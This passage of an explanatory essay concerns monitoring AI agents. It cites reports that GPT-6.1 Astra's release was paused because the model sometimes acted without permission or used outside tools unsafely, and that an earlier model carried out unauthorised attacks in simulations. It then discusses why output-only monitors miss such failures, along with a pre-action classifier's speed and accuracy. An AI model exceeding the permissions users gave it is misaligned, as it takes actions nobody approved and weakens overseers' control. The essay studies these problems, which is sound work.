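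Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. Neither report gives a failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute had separately found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

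A cost model that is given only the final reply could not detect most of these failures. "I have updated the file" looks harmless whether or not the user allowed the update, and whether or not the agent made it. The cost model would need a record of what the user permitted and what the agent did. The robot that had to keep track of whether it had switched off an alarm posed a similar problem, but here the permission may be vaguely worded and spread over a long conversation.

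A classifier that reviews each action before it happens could use such a record. *Jev-Guard* (2026) checks agents' actions against policies that users can edit. A full review takes about 240 milliseconds, which would add four minutes to a run of 1,000 actions. On a benchmark of security flaws in code, the classifier's accuracy was 97% for single functions but only 50% for functions in pairs.

Even with a complete record, somebody has to decide what the user's request allows. A user who asks an agent to fix a broken website probably wants it to edit the site's code, but may not want it to reset a password or contact the hosting company. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that Jain said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within permitted limits. An agent that asked before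 every step would rarely exceed its authority, but with so many steps to approve, the user would save little work.
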